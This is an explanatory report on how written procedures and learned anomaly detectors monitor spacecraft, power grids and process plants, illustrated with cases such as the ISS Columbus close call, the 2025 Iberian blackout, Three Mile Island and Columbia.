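# Operator-Written Procedures and Learned Detectors for Monitoring Safety-Critical Systems

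## What does a monitor do, and what should be asked of it?

Spacecraft, power grids, and chemical and nuclear plants are safety-critical systems because a failure can kill people or destroy irreplaceable equipment. They have more sensors than any person could watch, so their operators (the flight controllers, grid dispatchers, and plant operators who run these systems and are responsible for them) rely on automatic monitors. A monitor compares measurements with a description of how the system should behave, and raises an alert or takes an action when they don't match.

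That account can come from people or from data. In a written procedure, operators or engineers write a limit, a rule or a sequence of steps, such as "if the coolant falls below this temperature, stop the pump". A learned detector is a program that fits a model of normal behaviour to past data and scores how far new data depart from it, so nobody has to choose a limit for each sensor. Companies that build AI systems face much the same choice when they use one AI system to monitor another. They can give the monitor written rules or train it on examples.

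### From a reading to a response

The International Space Station sheds its heat through two loops of pumped ammonia, A and B. In loop A, a valve normally holds the coolant at around 4°C by mixing cold ammonia from the radiators with warm ammonia that has bypassed them. NASA's *ISS Columbus Heat Exchanger Close Call Investigation Case Study* reports that on 11 December 2013 the valve stopped closing properly and the loop cooled to around −32°C.

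The first sign was a temperature reading, which is only an estimate. NASA's *Fault Management Handbook* (2012), a draft guide for spacecraft engineers, says that no monitor observes the true state of a system, because every sensor has some error and delay and can break. The handbook therefore describes detection in three steps. A threshold separates acceptable readings from unacceptable ones, a filter checks that a bad reading is real, and a notification goes out only after that check. The usual filter is a "three-strike" counter, which waits for three bad readings in a row.

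Suppose a sensor reports once a second and noise corrupts one reading in a thousand. If the monitor alerts on every corrupted reading, it raises about 86 false alerts a day. If it alerts only after three abnormal readings in a row, and the corrupted readings are independent, it raises roughly one false alert in 30 years, because the probability of three corrupted readings in a row is one in a billion. This rule delays real alerts by two seconds. It doesn't help when a sensor has failed and stays wrong, so engineers also cross-check the sensor against a different kind of measurement.

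Software on the station shut loop A down for under-temperature, according to NASA's *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2013), and an alarm sounded in the cabin. ISA-18.2, the process industries' standard on alarms, defines an alarm as a sight or sound that indicates to the operator a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response", as quoted in Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021). A limit can also trigger a control action or a log entry without being an alarm, according to *Alarm Management*, a guide from the safety consultancy exida.

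Detection had shown that the loop was too cold, but not why. NASA divides diagnosis into isolation, which finds where the cause lies, and identification, which finds what the cause is. Mission Control soon isolated the trouble to the flow control valve. *NASA studying cooling problem on space station* (Harwood, 2013) reported that it was still unclear that day whether the valve's hardware or its software was to blame. Engineers use the term "ambiguity group" for a set of possible causes that the available data cannot tell apart. To narrow the group, controllers spent hours commanding the valve through its full range, five degrees at a time.

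Before they had the answer, they restarted the pump, moved heat loads to loop B and switched off equipment that loop B could not cool. Managers later decided to replace the whole pump module by spacewalk. NASA notes that a response often does not require identifying the cause, because taking the suspect component out of use may be enough. The handbook distinguishes responses that restore the function (switching to a spare), responses that mask the failure (two healthy computers outvoting a broken third), and responses that change the goal (abandoning the day's science to save the spacecraft). Engineers choose an automatic response when they design the system, and the detection only triggers it.

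While everyone worked on the valve, the water in a heat exchanger fell below freezing point. The exchanger passes heat from water pipes in Columbus, the European laboratory module, to the ammonia outside. Onboard software had routed the cold ammonia through a bypass line, controllers had stopped the water flow, and the exchanger's heaters were off. Ice could have ruptured the exchanger and let high-pressure ammonia into the cabin. One console team watched the water side, another the ammonia side and a third the laboratory's own loops, but none of them noticed the danger. NASA's investigators found that no sensor measured the temperature of the exchanger's core directly. Neither a threshold nor a learned model can help with a quantity that nobody measures.

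The whole chain also has to be fast enough. NASA defines time to criticality as the time a failure takes to spread from its origin to an effect that irrevocably compromises an objective. A monitor is of full use only if

sensor delay + transmission + filtering + decision + response < time to criticality.

When a person is part of the chain, the total response time includes the time they spend thinking. A small fault can also be harder to catch in time than a violent one. A large propellant leak crosses a threshold immediately, while a small one may drain too much propellant before anyone detects it.

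### Three settings

Spacecraft, grids and plants differ mainly in how much time there is to respond and in whether they have a safe state, a condition in which they can wait without harm.

A spacecraft is often out of contact, or in contact only after a long delay. NASA calculated that Voyager 1 would reach a distance of one light-day from Earth on 18 November 2026. At that range, a controller waits two days to see the result of a command. Safe mode makes this delay tolerable: the craft stops its science work, keeps its power supply positive and holds a radio link with Earth until people can work out what happened. Safe mode is of little use during an orbit insertion, which happens once and cannot be postponed. During the insertion, the craft needs to be fail-operational, meaning that it can carry on through a fault. For the rest of the cruise, it only needs to be fail-safe, meaning that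 it preserves its most important functions.

Grid dispatchers have constant contact with their system but hardly any time to act. On 28 April 2025 continental Spain and Portugal lost power in a cascade, described in the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators. At 12:32:57 generators supplying 355 megawatts near Granada disconnected because the voltage was too high. Two larger losses followed, at 12:33:16 and 12:33:17, and by 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first trip, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. Spain had shunt reactors, which pull the voltage down, but staff switched them by hand. About 58 per cent of the reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and staff could not connect the rest in time. Automatic load shedding, which cuts off some customers to keep the others supplied, activated but could not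 stop a collapse that began with overvoltage. A grid also has no equivalent of safe mode, because shutting it down would cause the blackout that operators are trying to prevent.

Plant operators can usually shut the plant down. According to the scope text of ISA's alarm standard, alarms in a process plant can come from both the ordinary control system and a safety instrumented system. The safety system is meant to bring the process to a safe state if ordinary control fails. Shutdown interrupts production, and a nuclear reactor still needs cooling after the chain reaction stops, but shutting down gives operators time that a dispatcher does not have.

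### Who wrote it, who carries it out, who acts

People who argue about "automatic" monitoring often conflate three questions: who wrote the criterion, who or what applies it, and whether the result is advice to a person or an action that needs no human involvement. Four familiar devices differ on these questions.

| Device | Source of the criterion | Who or what carries it out | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
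| Limit check | Engineers write it | Software or a hardware switch | An alarm, or automatic action |
| Paper checklist | Engineers and operators write it | A person | Instructions that a person acts on |
| Outlier detector | An algorithm fits it to past data | Software | Usually a score, as advice |
| Learned controller | An algorithm fits it to data | Software | Automatic action |

A learned controller is one kind of learned policy, a mapping from observations to alarms or actions that is fitted to data rather than written by hand. The pump shutdown on the space station was fully automatic but involved no learning. Conversely, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes machine learning that gives dispatchers real-time recommendations and leaves the decision to them.

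Operators can also hand a written criterion over to software without replacing it with a learned one. *COLUMBUS IFHX Isolation FDIR* (2018) reports that in October 2015, after the Columbus close call, a NASA board approved the general concept of closing the heat exchanger's valves automatically as part of the response to a leak. The software closes the valves under conditions that engineers still set.

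NASA distinguishes automation, which is how work is divided between machines and people, from autonomy, which is where decisions are made. A crew that handles its own emergencies without calling Earth is autonomous from the ground, even if it does everything by hand.

The table oversimplifies where the criterion comes from, because people still choose the data a learned detector learns from. In *Ares I-X Ground Diagnostic Prototype*, Schwabacher, Martin and colleagues trained a detector for a NASA test rocket on 33 measurements from seven Space Shuttle flights, and tuned a setting that controls how finely the program divides normal behaviour into clusters. The choice of data and the setting were both human judgements, and they are harder to find afterwards than a number in a rule book.

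### Fault, anomaly and novelty

Engineers define these terms differently. NASA's handbook defines a fault as the cause that explains a failure. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, from the International Federation of Automatic Control, reproduces terminology that defines a fault as an unpermitted deviation of some property of the system and reserves "failure" for a permanent interruption. Schwabacher and colleagues tie fault detection to a loss of function, and this report uses "fault" in that sense from here on. An anomaly is behaviour that deserves concern, whether or not anything has failed. A novelty is anything unlike the training data.

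An outlier detector measures novelty, which causes trouble because something new is not always a fault. Before the Ares I-X rocket flew in October 2009, the learned detector flagged the positions of two actuators that steer the engine nozzle, though nothing was wrong with them. Technicians had pinned the actuators to the nozzle in recent Shuttle tests but left them unpinned this time, so the actuators moved further than they ever had in the Shuttle data. Schwabacher and colleagues put "false alarms" in quotation marks because the detector had found a real novelty, even though it was not a fault. A detector can also miss a fault that is not novel. If a pump was already failing while the training data was being collected, its symptoms count as normal.

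### Counting the mistakes

A false alarm is an alert raised when there is no fault, and a miss is a fault that triggers no alert. In a hypothetical example, a monitor watches a pump for 1,000 shifts, and the pump has a fault in ten of them.

| | Fault present | No fault |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 8 | 12 (false alarms) |
| No alert | 2 (misses) | 978 |

Precision is the share of alerts that are genuine, here 8 / (8 + 12) = 40 per cent. Recall is the share of faults that produce an alert, here 8 / (8 + 2) = 80 per cent. Plain accuracy, the share of all shifts that the monitor gets right, is misleading in this case. This monitor scores 98.6 per cent, but one that never raised an alert would score 99 per cent.

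Precision also depends on how rare faults are. If the pump failed in one shift per thousand instead of ten, the same monitor, with the same recall and the same rate of false alarms on healthy shifts, would have a precision of only about 6 per cent, and about fifteen in sixteen alerts would be false. Testing on a set full of simulated faults can therefore greatly overstate a monitor's precision. Loosening a limit usually reduces false alarms but increases misses, and tightening it does the reverse, so either figure means little without the other. An alert that arrives after the time to criticality has passed should also count as a miss, though published counts do not always treat it as one.

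### Auditability, calibrated trust and graceful failure

Two monitors with the same precision and recall can still differ in ways that matter to the people who answer for them.

Auditability is how far an outsider can establish what a monitor will do, why it acted as it did, and who approved it. The test is whether an engineer from another organisation, given the monitor's documentation and a day of recorded readings, can predict which readings will raise an alert, explain an alert from last month, and name the person who signed off the criterion. A monitor can pass this test even if its criterion is wrong. The Columbus investigators, for example, could trace the decision to stop the water flow to a numbered written instruction that was wrong.

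Trust in a monitor is calibrated when operators' reliance on it matches how reliable it is. Machine-learning researchers measure something similar in their models with the expected calibration error, which *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields* (Dymond, 2021) describes. It groups a model's predictions by their stated confidence and compares that confidence with the accuracy in each group. If predictions made at 90 per cent confidence prove right 60 per cent of the time, the gap for that group is 30 points. Researchers can measure operators' trust in a similar way by asking them what share of alerts they think are genuine and what share of faults they think the monitor catches, then comparing their answers with the precision and recall calculated from the log. This is best done separately for each operating mode, a phase such as start-up or eclipse in which different readings count as normal,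 because models are prone to confident errors on unfamiliar data. Counting how many alerts operators follow up is not enough, because someone who knows that six alerts in ten are false may still be right to check every one if checking is quick and a missed fault would be serious.

The idea of graceful failure developed separately in engineering and in machine learning. In engineering, it means that a system loses as little performance as possible when parts of it stop working. In machine learning, Dymond explains, the aim is to limit the loss in performance as the data move away from those used in training. For a monitor, both mean failing in a way that is noticed, limited in its effects and recoverable. Engineers can test for this in a rehearsal by deliberately unplugging a sensor, freezing a reading at its last good value, or running the system in a mode that neither the rules nor the training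 data cover. They can then check whether anyone notices within the time to criticality, what else stops working, and how long it takes to get back to normal. Shortly before the Ares I-X launch, gaps in the data, which the engineers had expected only during ascent, caused the rule-based part of the monitor to raise a few false alarms. The failure was mild, as the engineers saw the alarms, found the cause and changed the code after the launch.

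## How does a monitor built from written procedures work?

The simplest written procedure is a limit on one reading. An engineer sets a maximum, a minimum or both, and software checks every new reading against them. *Anomaly Detection for Next-Generation Space Launch Ground Operations* (Spirkovska, Iverson and colleagues) describes software for NASA's Kennedy Space Center that lets engineers set several limits on the same reading and grade them as advisory, caution and warning. For a spacecraft battery that normally stays between 10 and 35°C, the three limits might be 38, 41 and 45°C. Operators would watch the battery more closely at the first limit, prepare to stop charging it at the second, and stop at the third if software had not already done so.

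A battery that warms from 15 to 34°C in ten minutes crosses none of these limits, but something is probably wrong with it. Engineers can also limit the change since the previous reading, or the trend over a longer period. The change between two readings shows a problem quickly but is noisy, because it combines the errors of both. A trend over ten readings is steadier but slower to react.

Limits often have to change with the operating mode. An aircraft engine may have low oil pressure for a few seconds after it starts, but in cruise the same reading is a serious concern. A single limit for both modes would either raise a false alarm at every start or miss a real loss of pressure in flight. Chemical plants have the same problem, and InTech's *Applying Alarm Management* (2019) notes that each operating state may need its own alarms and set points. Someone has to write each set of limits, and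 the monitor must reliably detect which mode the system is in.

### Three readings in a row

Noise pushes some readings over a limit while the true value is still below it. The spacecraft operability standard from ECSS (2025), the body that sets Europe's space engineering standards, forbids on-board monitors from triggering on a single sample. The usual solution is a persistence counter, such as the three-strike rule.

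Suppose the battery's warning limit is 45°C, the software takes a reading once a minute, and noise pushes 1 per cent of a healthy battery's readings over the limit. If the errors are independent, the probability that three consecutive readings exceed the limit is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Waiting for three such readings therefore cuts false trips from about 14 a day to about one every two years.

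The benefit is much smaller when bad readings are not independent. If interference lasts for minutes, so that one bad reading makes the next one bad half the time, the probability of three bad readings in a row is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in 400. Waiting for a fourth reading halves that probability, whereas it would cut it a hundredfold if the noise were independent.

The counter also costs time. A monitor that acts on one reading notices real overheating within a minute, but one that waits for three can take up to three minutes. The engineer has to set the limit low enough for the response to take effect before the battery suffers damage:

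limit ≤ damage temperature − heating rate × (3 × sampling interval + response time).

Suppose damage starts at 60°C and the worst expected fault heats the battery by 2°C a minute. If the monitor takes three minutes to detect the fault and switching off the charger takes another two minutes to work, the limit can be no higher than 60 − 2 × (3 + 2) = 50°C. The chosen limit of 45°C leaves a margin of 5°C. For a fault that heats the battery by 10°C a minute, the same calculation gives a limit of 10°C, the bottom of the normal range. A limit that low would trigger during normal operation, so the engineer has to sample more often, count fewer readings or fit a hardware cut-out.

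A counter can also make the monitor miss faults. One good reading resets the counter, so an intermittent fault that repeatedly gives two bad readings and then a good one never triggers it. If the true temperature is right at the limit and half the readings are over, it takes 14 readings on average to get three high readings in a row.

On Herschel, the European Space Agency's infrared observatory, each check of this kind was an entry in a table that controllers could edit from the ground. *Monitoring table maintenance* (Manganelli, 2010) describes the fields in each entry. The battery entry below is an invented example.

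| Field | Battery example |
|---|---|
| Parameter | Battery temperature |
| Monitoring interval | 480 eighths of a second, or one minute |
| Repetition number | 3 |
| Check value | 45°C |
| Check type | Larger than |
| First event | "Battery hot", after three bad readings |
| Second event | "Battery back in range", after three good readings |

The count applies in both directions, so a temperature that hovers around the limit doesn't produce repeated alternating messages. The first event can also start an action stored on board. Controllers could link an entry to the on or off status of a piece of equipment, and the software disabled the check when that status changed.

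### Rules that combine checks

An if-then rule uses more than one check to select an action. Airbus Defence and Space's *ADAP Project Executive Summary Report* (2023) describes satellites with a sensor for pitch and roll. If the sensor's status bits are wrong, the software marks the sensor as failed and switches to a spare. But the fault may be in the interface unit that passes on the bits, so a second check becomes active after the first sensor failure. If the bits are still wrong, the software switches the interface unit. The second check has a shorter persistence count, so it reacts before the sensor check.

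Engineers can easily write such rules when they know how a few readings relate, such as the temperature and pressure of a gas in a tank. Spirkovska and colleagues point out that writing them takes more work as the number of readings grows, and is harder when the relationships are not obvious. Ten readings form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, not counting groups of three.

### Layers of protection on a spacecraft

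ECSS requires designers to handle each failure at the lowest level that can deal with it, and to pass it up a level when that does not work. The lowest level might resend a command on a data bus, and the next might switch to spare equipment. The highest level is the team on the ground.

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) uses two layers of on-board fault protection, according to Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*. A subsystem handles a fault itself if it can recover without disturbing the others, and the main computer usually handles faults that affect the whole craft. Persistence counters help keep the layers in order, because a longer count in one check gives another check time to detect the fault first.

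JPL generally automates a response only when ground controllers could not respond in time. On Cassini, which orbited Saturn, a valve that failed to close could have raised the tank pressure to a catastrophic level before the first bad reading reached Earth, more than an hour later.

Safe mode is the most general response. Morgan gives the sequence for a short circuit in one of Cassini's three generators:

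1. The power subsystem finds the voltage below its threshold for the full persistence period.
2. It isolates all three generators, switches off non-essential equipment, restores a steady voltage and turns on essential equipment, including the main computer.
3. It sets status flags, which the main computer reads once it is running.
4. The main computer reconnects the two healthy generators and starts the safe-mode response.
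5. That response turns the instruments off, puts the hardware in a safe state, selects low data rates and switches to a low-gain antenna, which needs less precise pointing.

On most JPL spacecraft, safe mode also stops the running command sequence and turns the spacecraft to an attitude where it will neither overheat nor freeze. These steps are much the same whatever triggered safe mode.

A monitor can also respond when no commands arrive. Cassini had a timer, usually set to several days, that restarted whenever a command arrived from Earth. If the timer reached zero, the software acted as if the craft could no longer receive commands. It put the craft into safe mode and waited 15 hours for a command. It then swapped radio units one group at a time, with waits of five to seven hours, and eventually changed to the other main computer. The sequence repeated until a command got through. JPL's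 other responses eventually disable themselves, so a false alarm cannot keep them running forever.

ECSS allows a craft to enter safe mode only when a critical system-level function is affected, and requires that it be able to reach a stable condition from any starting point. Only a high-priority hardware command may interrupt the transition. Ground operators control recovery. For deep-space missions, ECSS recommends that the craft be able to wait without contact for at least ten days longer than the longest solar conjunction, when the Sun interferes with the radio link. If something prevents safe mode from working, such as a solar flare that disrupts the star trackers, the craft falls back to a simpler survival mode. These modes depend on correct settings, and wrong thruster settings contributed to the loss of Japan's Hitomi observatory in 2016.

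JPL normally puts a spacecraft's safety first when responding to a fault, but during a critical event, the response must first let the event finish on time.

### Alarms and automatic shutdown in plants

In a process plant, a person responds to each alarm, so every unnecessary alarm takes attention from the others. In a review called rationalisation, a team decides which alarms should exist. Dunn and Sands (2020), who helped lead the committees behind the two main alarm management standards, ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682, say in *Alarm management questions that everyone asks* that the two are almost the same.

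The team checks each candidate against the definition of an alarm. According to ISA, the team then records the type, set point, cause, consequence and operator action for each candidate that passes. Dunn and Sands add the response time to this list, and IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* also covers allowable response times.

For a high-level alarm on a solvent tank, the record might list a stopped outlet pump as the cause, an overflow as the consequence and closing the inlet valve as the response. If the tank fills by 1 per cent of its capacity a minute and the alarm sounds at 80 per cent, the operator has 20 minutes to close the valve before the tank is full. A message that the pump is running requires no response, so it belongs on a display or in a log. Process Online's *Improving alarm management with ISA-18.2* recommends showing operators the recorded cause,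 consequence, action and time on screen when they need them.

In a planning example with about 4,500 alarms at each site, Dunn and Sands assume that the review team will add or remove half of them and change the priority or set point of about 80 per cent. A review can do harm. One of the two writers saw reportable incidents after a well-known contractor had "rationalized critical alarms out of existence".

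Targets for alarm rates are based on how many alarms an operator can handle. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) gives a target of about one alarm every ten minutes per operator console, assuming that an operator needs that long to assess a problem, act and see the process recover. More than ten alarms in ten minutes is an alarm flood, and a good system is in flood less than 1 per cent of the time. About 80 per cent of alarms should have low priority, 15 per cent medium and 5 per cent high. Some alarms repeat because a reading flickers around its limit. Engineers can stop these with a delay or with a deadband, which means that an alarm that sounds at 80 per cent clears only below, say, 78 per cent.

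The safety instrumented system, the plant's backup to ordinary control, needs its own equipment. On the solvent tank, a second level sensor might send its reading to a separate logic solver, the device that evaluates the rule. The solver would then close a separate inlet valve at 95 per cent. If the alarm and the shutdown shared a sensor that stuck at 70 per cent, neither would work. Separation also lets engineers change the ordinary controls without affecting the shutdown. Guidance from the 61508 Association (2023), an industry group for functional safety, covers separation of the sensors, logic solvers, valves and wiring, and describes arrangements from physically separate equipment, often from different suppliers, to a common system. ECSS similarly requires failure detection on spacecraft to be independent of normal control, for example by using different sensors.

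### Emergency procedures that don't start with a diagnosis

On 28 March 1979, mechanical malfunctions started an accident at the Three Mile Island 2 nuclear reactor in Pennsylvania. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that human errors made it much worse. A relief valve had stuck open and was letting coolant escape, but the operators misread the plant's condition and cut back the emergency water supply.

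Emergency procedures at the time were event-based. *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants* (Lochbaum, 2016) explains that staff had to work out what had happened before they knew which steps to follow. Even after a correct diagnosis, the procedure helped little if the equipment it relied on was unavailable.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission then required plants to upgrade their procedures. According to NRC's *Task HF4*, the aim was to let operators control an upset without first diagnosing the event that caused it. Such procedures are called symptom-based. An event-based procedure for a broken pipe begins once the operator has concluded that a pipe is broken, whereas a symptom-based one begins with a reading. If the water level in the reactor is falling, the operator adds water with whatever pump is working, then checks the level again. An early mistake about the cause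 does less damage because the next reading can still lead to the right action.

These procedures are harder to write because the steps have to be safe for every fault that could produce the symptom. The NRC began auditing the upgraded procedures in 1984, and in 1986 it warned the industry that many plants were not developing or using them properly. In 1988 it shifted its inspections from checking paperwork compliance to checking whether the procedures were technically sound and usable.

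### Operating limits and remedial action schemes

Grid dispatchers also work with alarms and limits, but many of the limits concern failures that have not happened yet. Suppose two parallel lines can each carry 600 megawatts and are carrying 500 each. Both readings are normal, but if one line fails, the other has to carry 1,000 megawatts and overloads. Contingency analysis software checks for such cases by calculating what would happen if the grid lost a component.

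North American dispatchers distinguish system operating limits from interconnection reliability operating limits, whose violation could spread instability or outages across a wide area. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) reports that dispatchers typically must act immediately when an interconnection limit is violated, within five minutes of a severe frequency deviation, and within 30 minutes when a voltage-based operating limit is violated. A large disturbance can violate several limits at once and set off hundreds or thousands of alarms. *Digital Twin + AI* (Choi, Jain and Zhang, 2024) describes the decision that follows as a sequence: establish whether a reading is abnormal and why, work out what will happen if it persists, compare the options, act, and verify the result.

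The written procedures for these situations also have weaknesses. Cassiadoro and colleagues report that dispatchers may have to consult several documents during one event, some of them contradictory. Engineers also often calculate limits offline with a different grid model from the one used to detect violations. Dispatchers cannot follow a procedure for a problem they don't know about, as happened when an Ohio utility's alarm software failed before the 2003 blackout.

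Some disturbances leave no time for a dispatcher to act, so engineers write automatic responses in advance, called remedial action schemes. FERC, the US energy regulator, has approved the official definition of such a scheme as one that detects "predetermined System conditions" and takes corrective action, such as disconnecting generators or customers or reconfiguring the grid. In the two-line example, dispatchers could keep the total flow below 600 megawatts at all times, but this wastes capacity. Engineers could instead write a scheme that disconnects 400 megawatts of generation as soon as either line fails while the total is 1,000 megawatts. The surviving line then carries 600 megawatts, its maximum.

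Because the grid now depends on the scheme working, NERC's *PRC-012-2* (2023), the North American reliability standard for these schemes, requires that the grid still meet its performance requirements if one component fails when the scheme should operate. The standard exempts limited-impact schemes from this requirement, which are those that cannot contribute to a cascade or similar collapse whether they operate by mistake or fail to operate.

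A scheme responds only to the conditions its designers chose. The automatic load shedding that failed to stop the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal had the same weakness, because it is meant for a shortage of generation, not overvoltage.

### Where the knowledge comes from

Much of a procedure-based monitor comes from failure modes and effects analysis. *Reliability Engineering and Fault Management to Create Resilient Space Systems* (2019), from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describes a spacecraft whose fault management relied heavily on this method. Engineers list how each component can fail, trace the effects on the component, the spacecraft and the mission, and give each failure a severity level. For example, if a battery charger could get stuck on, they would trace the effects from an overheated battery to a loss of power and possibly of the mission. The high severity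 would justify a temperature limit and an automatic response.

In process plants, engineers identify the need for alarms in hazard studies and design reviews. The IChemE Safety Centre finds that at older plants it is often unclear why an alarm exists. Other rules come from past incidents. The Columbus close call led to rules for the space station's heat exchanger valves, and Three Mile Island led to rules for reactor procedures. Many of the numerical limits are based on designers' margins. ECSS requires enough distance between a reading's normal range and its limit to avoid false triggers, without compromising the mission's safety.

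According to Airbus Defence and Space, this method requires engineers to identify every feared event early in the project, make it observable, attach a suitable check and set the threshold correctly. JPL makes the task manageable by assuming that only one fault occurs at a time and that anything detected during the response is a symptom of that fault. JPL also does not usually require automatic protection against design errors or operators' mistakes.

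General responses reduce how much procedure writers have to foresee. On the Airbus satellites, very cold air high in the atmosphere in winter made it hard for the pitch and roll sensor to find the edge of the Earth. The sensor was not broken, so the equipment-level checks could not isolate the problem, and its noisy readings corrupted the estimate of where the satellite was pointing. A higher-level check on pointing then put the satellite into safe mode. This response interrupted the mission, but it worked even though nobody had anticipated the cause.

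The same layers did not prevent the failure of a payload antenna with a design error. Temperatures rose abruptly across the payload but stayed within their limits, and the antenna was permanently lost. A limit on the rate of change might have caught the rise, but an engineer would have had to include one before the fault appeared.

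## How does a learned detector work?

A learned detector can flag a fault that no engineer foresaw if the fault makes the readings look unlike the training data. Most train only on data from normal operation, because records of faults are rare. Spirkovska and colleagues call this approach almost a necessity for space systems, which engineers maintain so well that failure data hardly exist.

Developers who have plenty of fault data can instead train a classifier to tell normal operation from each kind of fault. *General Purpose Data-Driven System Monitoring for Space Operations* (Iverson, Martin and colleagues, 2012) describes one for NASA's J-2X rocket engine. Engineers simulated many faults and used them to train the classifier, which had few false alarms, misses or wrong diagnoses. But a classifier can identify only the kinds of fault in its training examples, and engineers can't simulate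 faults they haven't thought of.

### Boxes around normal behaviour

NASA's Inductive Monitoring System (IMS), which engineers also used for the Ares I-X rocket, describes normal operation as a set of boxes. The software turns each moment of data into a vector, an ordered list of values such as a pressure, a temperature and a valve position. It usually rescales each value to a percentage of its expected range, so that a variable with large numbers doesn't drown out the others. Iverson (2005), in *Inductive System Health Monitoring with Statistical Metrics*, gives the training steps:

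1. The first vector becomes the first box.
2. For each later vector, the software finds the nearest box, for example by measuring the distance to each box's centre.
3. If the vector lies inside that box, nothing changes.
4. If it lies outside but within a set distance, the software stretches the box to include it.
5. If it lies further away, it starts a new box.

During monitoring, the score is the distance from the new vector to the nearest box. A vector inside a box scores zero.

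In this invented example, a gas tank has limits of 20 to 60°C and 200 to 300 kilopascals. In the training data, the tank was either cool at low pressure or warm at high pressure, so training produced two boxes. The scaled values are in brackets.

| | Temperature | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Box A | 20–30°C (0–25) | 200–225 kPa (0–25) |
| Box B | 50–60°C (75–100) | 275–300 kPa (75–100) |
| New reading | 26°C (15) | 290 kPa (90) |

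Both new values pass their limit checks. The temperature fits box A, but the pressure is 65 points too high for it. The pressure fits box B, but the temperature is 60 points too low. Box B is nearer, so the score is 60. IMS also reports how much each variable contributed to the score, which here comes entirely from temperature. An operator who treated this as a diagnosis would look for the cause of a cold tank, although excess pressure in a cool tank explains the reading almost as well.

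The set distance in steps 4 and 5 determines how strict the detector is. With a very large distance, one box grows to cover the whole range, so the new reading scores zero and IMS does no more than a pair of limit checks. With a very small distance, the software creates many tight boxes, runs more slowly and flags harmless variation.

When a sensor drops out, IMS can ignore that variable in every box. But without the pressure sensor, the tank reading of 26°C falls inside box A and scores zero. Iverson and colleagues accepted this trade-off for Shuttle fuelling because ignoring a variable can cause misses but should not add false alarms.

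To set a caution level for the raw distance, Iverson ran extra normal data through the model, measured the standard deviation of the distances, and put the level at about two standard deviations. Roughly 96 per cent of normal readings should fall below it. At four readings a second, about ten normal readings a minute would still exceed it, so IMS can add a persistence counter.

### Two tests on archived failures

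In January 2003, about 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam struck the left wing of the Space Shuttle Columbia and breached its heat protection. Mission controllers noticed the first sign of damage only during re-entry, when the temperature of a brake line rose slightly. Columbia then broke up, killing all seven crew.

Iverson later trained one IMS model for each wing on data from ten earlier Columbia flights. Each model used readings from four temperature sensors, three of them expressed relative to the fourth because air temperatures differed between launches. The left wing's data produced 1,212 boxes and the right wing's 840. On the last ascent, the right wing's values stayed well below the caution level of 20. The left wing's values crossed that level soon after the foam struck and reached nearly three times the right wing's.

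According to Spirkovska and colleagues, traditional monitoring had shown no reading outside its limits, so IMS found something the limit checks could not. But Iverson ran the test after the accident, when investigators already knew which wing to examine. One accident also can't show how often the model would flag a healthy wing.

The second test used data from one of the four large gyroscopes that control the space station's orientation. It failed in 2002 after growing vibration damaged a bearing. In *Data Mining Applications for Space Mission Operations System Health Monitoring*, Iverson trained IMS on a month of normal data from before the failure, with 13 variables including vibration, bearing temperature and electrical current. The score began to indicate abnormal behaviour more than 14 hours before the failure, though Spirkovska and colleagues report nearly 15 hours. This was again a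 single known failure, but NASA found the result useful enough to run IMS continuously on the flight controllers' console.

### Distance to the nearest neighbours

A box can contain empty space between the readings that formed it. Nearest-neighbour methods avoid this by comparing each reading directly with the stored readings. NASA's Orca program averages the distances to the *k* closest readings, where the user chooses *k*. With *k* = 3, a reading whose neighbours are 1, 2 and 3 points away scores 2. If the tank reading's closest neighbours are 60, 62 and 64 points away, it scores 62.

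Suppose the archive contains five readings from an earlier fault that nobody noticed. When the fault returns, a detector with *k* = 3 gives the new readings a low score, because their three nearest neighbours all come from the earlier fault. With *k* = 20, at least 15 of the neighbours come from normal operation, so the score stays high.

Iverson reports how Orca and IMS compared with human analysts. After the Columbia accident, NASA fitted 132 accelerometers along the leading edges of the Shuttle's wings to detect impacts. For one launch of Atlantis, engineers examined graphs by eye and identified 6 critical events, 23 probable ones and 2 questionable ones. Orca placed all 6 critical events among its top 50 outliers. IMS flagged 334 events, including all 6 critical, 18 of the 23 probable and both questionable ones. Most of the extra events came from vibrations that shook the whole vehicle.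 The events the engineers identified were also only suspected problems, and none turned out to have caused damage.

EUMETSAT, which operates Europe's weather satellites, applies a nearest-neighbour method to one sensor at a time. *Enhancing Machine Learning Analysis of Satellite HKTM* (Trollope, Van Der Steichel and colleagues, 2025) explains that the software summarises each orbit by the minimum, maximum, average and standard deviation of the sensor's readings, then compares it with the orbits in the training data. In one case, the average of a regulated voltage fell while its minimum and maximum stayed the same. A limit on individual readings would not catch such a change, but the lower average moved the orbits away from their neighbours. Engineers judged a similar dip in another week to be a harmless novelty rather than a fault.

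### Principal components in process plants

A chemical plant may have hundreds of sensors, but MacGregor and Kourti (1995), in *Statistical Process Control of Multivariate Processes*, point out that only a few underlying events drive the process at any time. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses this by finding the few combinations of measurements, called components, that account for most of the normal variation.

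The software first subtracts each measurement's normal average and divides by its standard deviation, which gives a vector *z*. Let *p₁* to *p_A* be the directions of the *A* components that the engineer keeps, and *λ₁* to *λ_A* the variances of the normal data along them. For a new reading, the software calculates its position along each component and then rebuilds the reading from those positions:

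*tᵢ* = *pᵢ* · *z*

*ẑ* = *t₁p₁* + … + *t_A p_A*

It then calculates two scores, T-squared and the squared prediction error (SPE, also called Q):

T² = *t₁*²/*λ₁* + … + *t_A*²/*λ_A*

SPE = the sum of (*zⱼ* − *ẑⱼ*)² over all measurements *j*

T-squared measures how far the reading has moved in the usual directions. SPE measures the part of the reading that those directions cannot explain.

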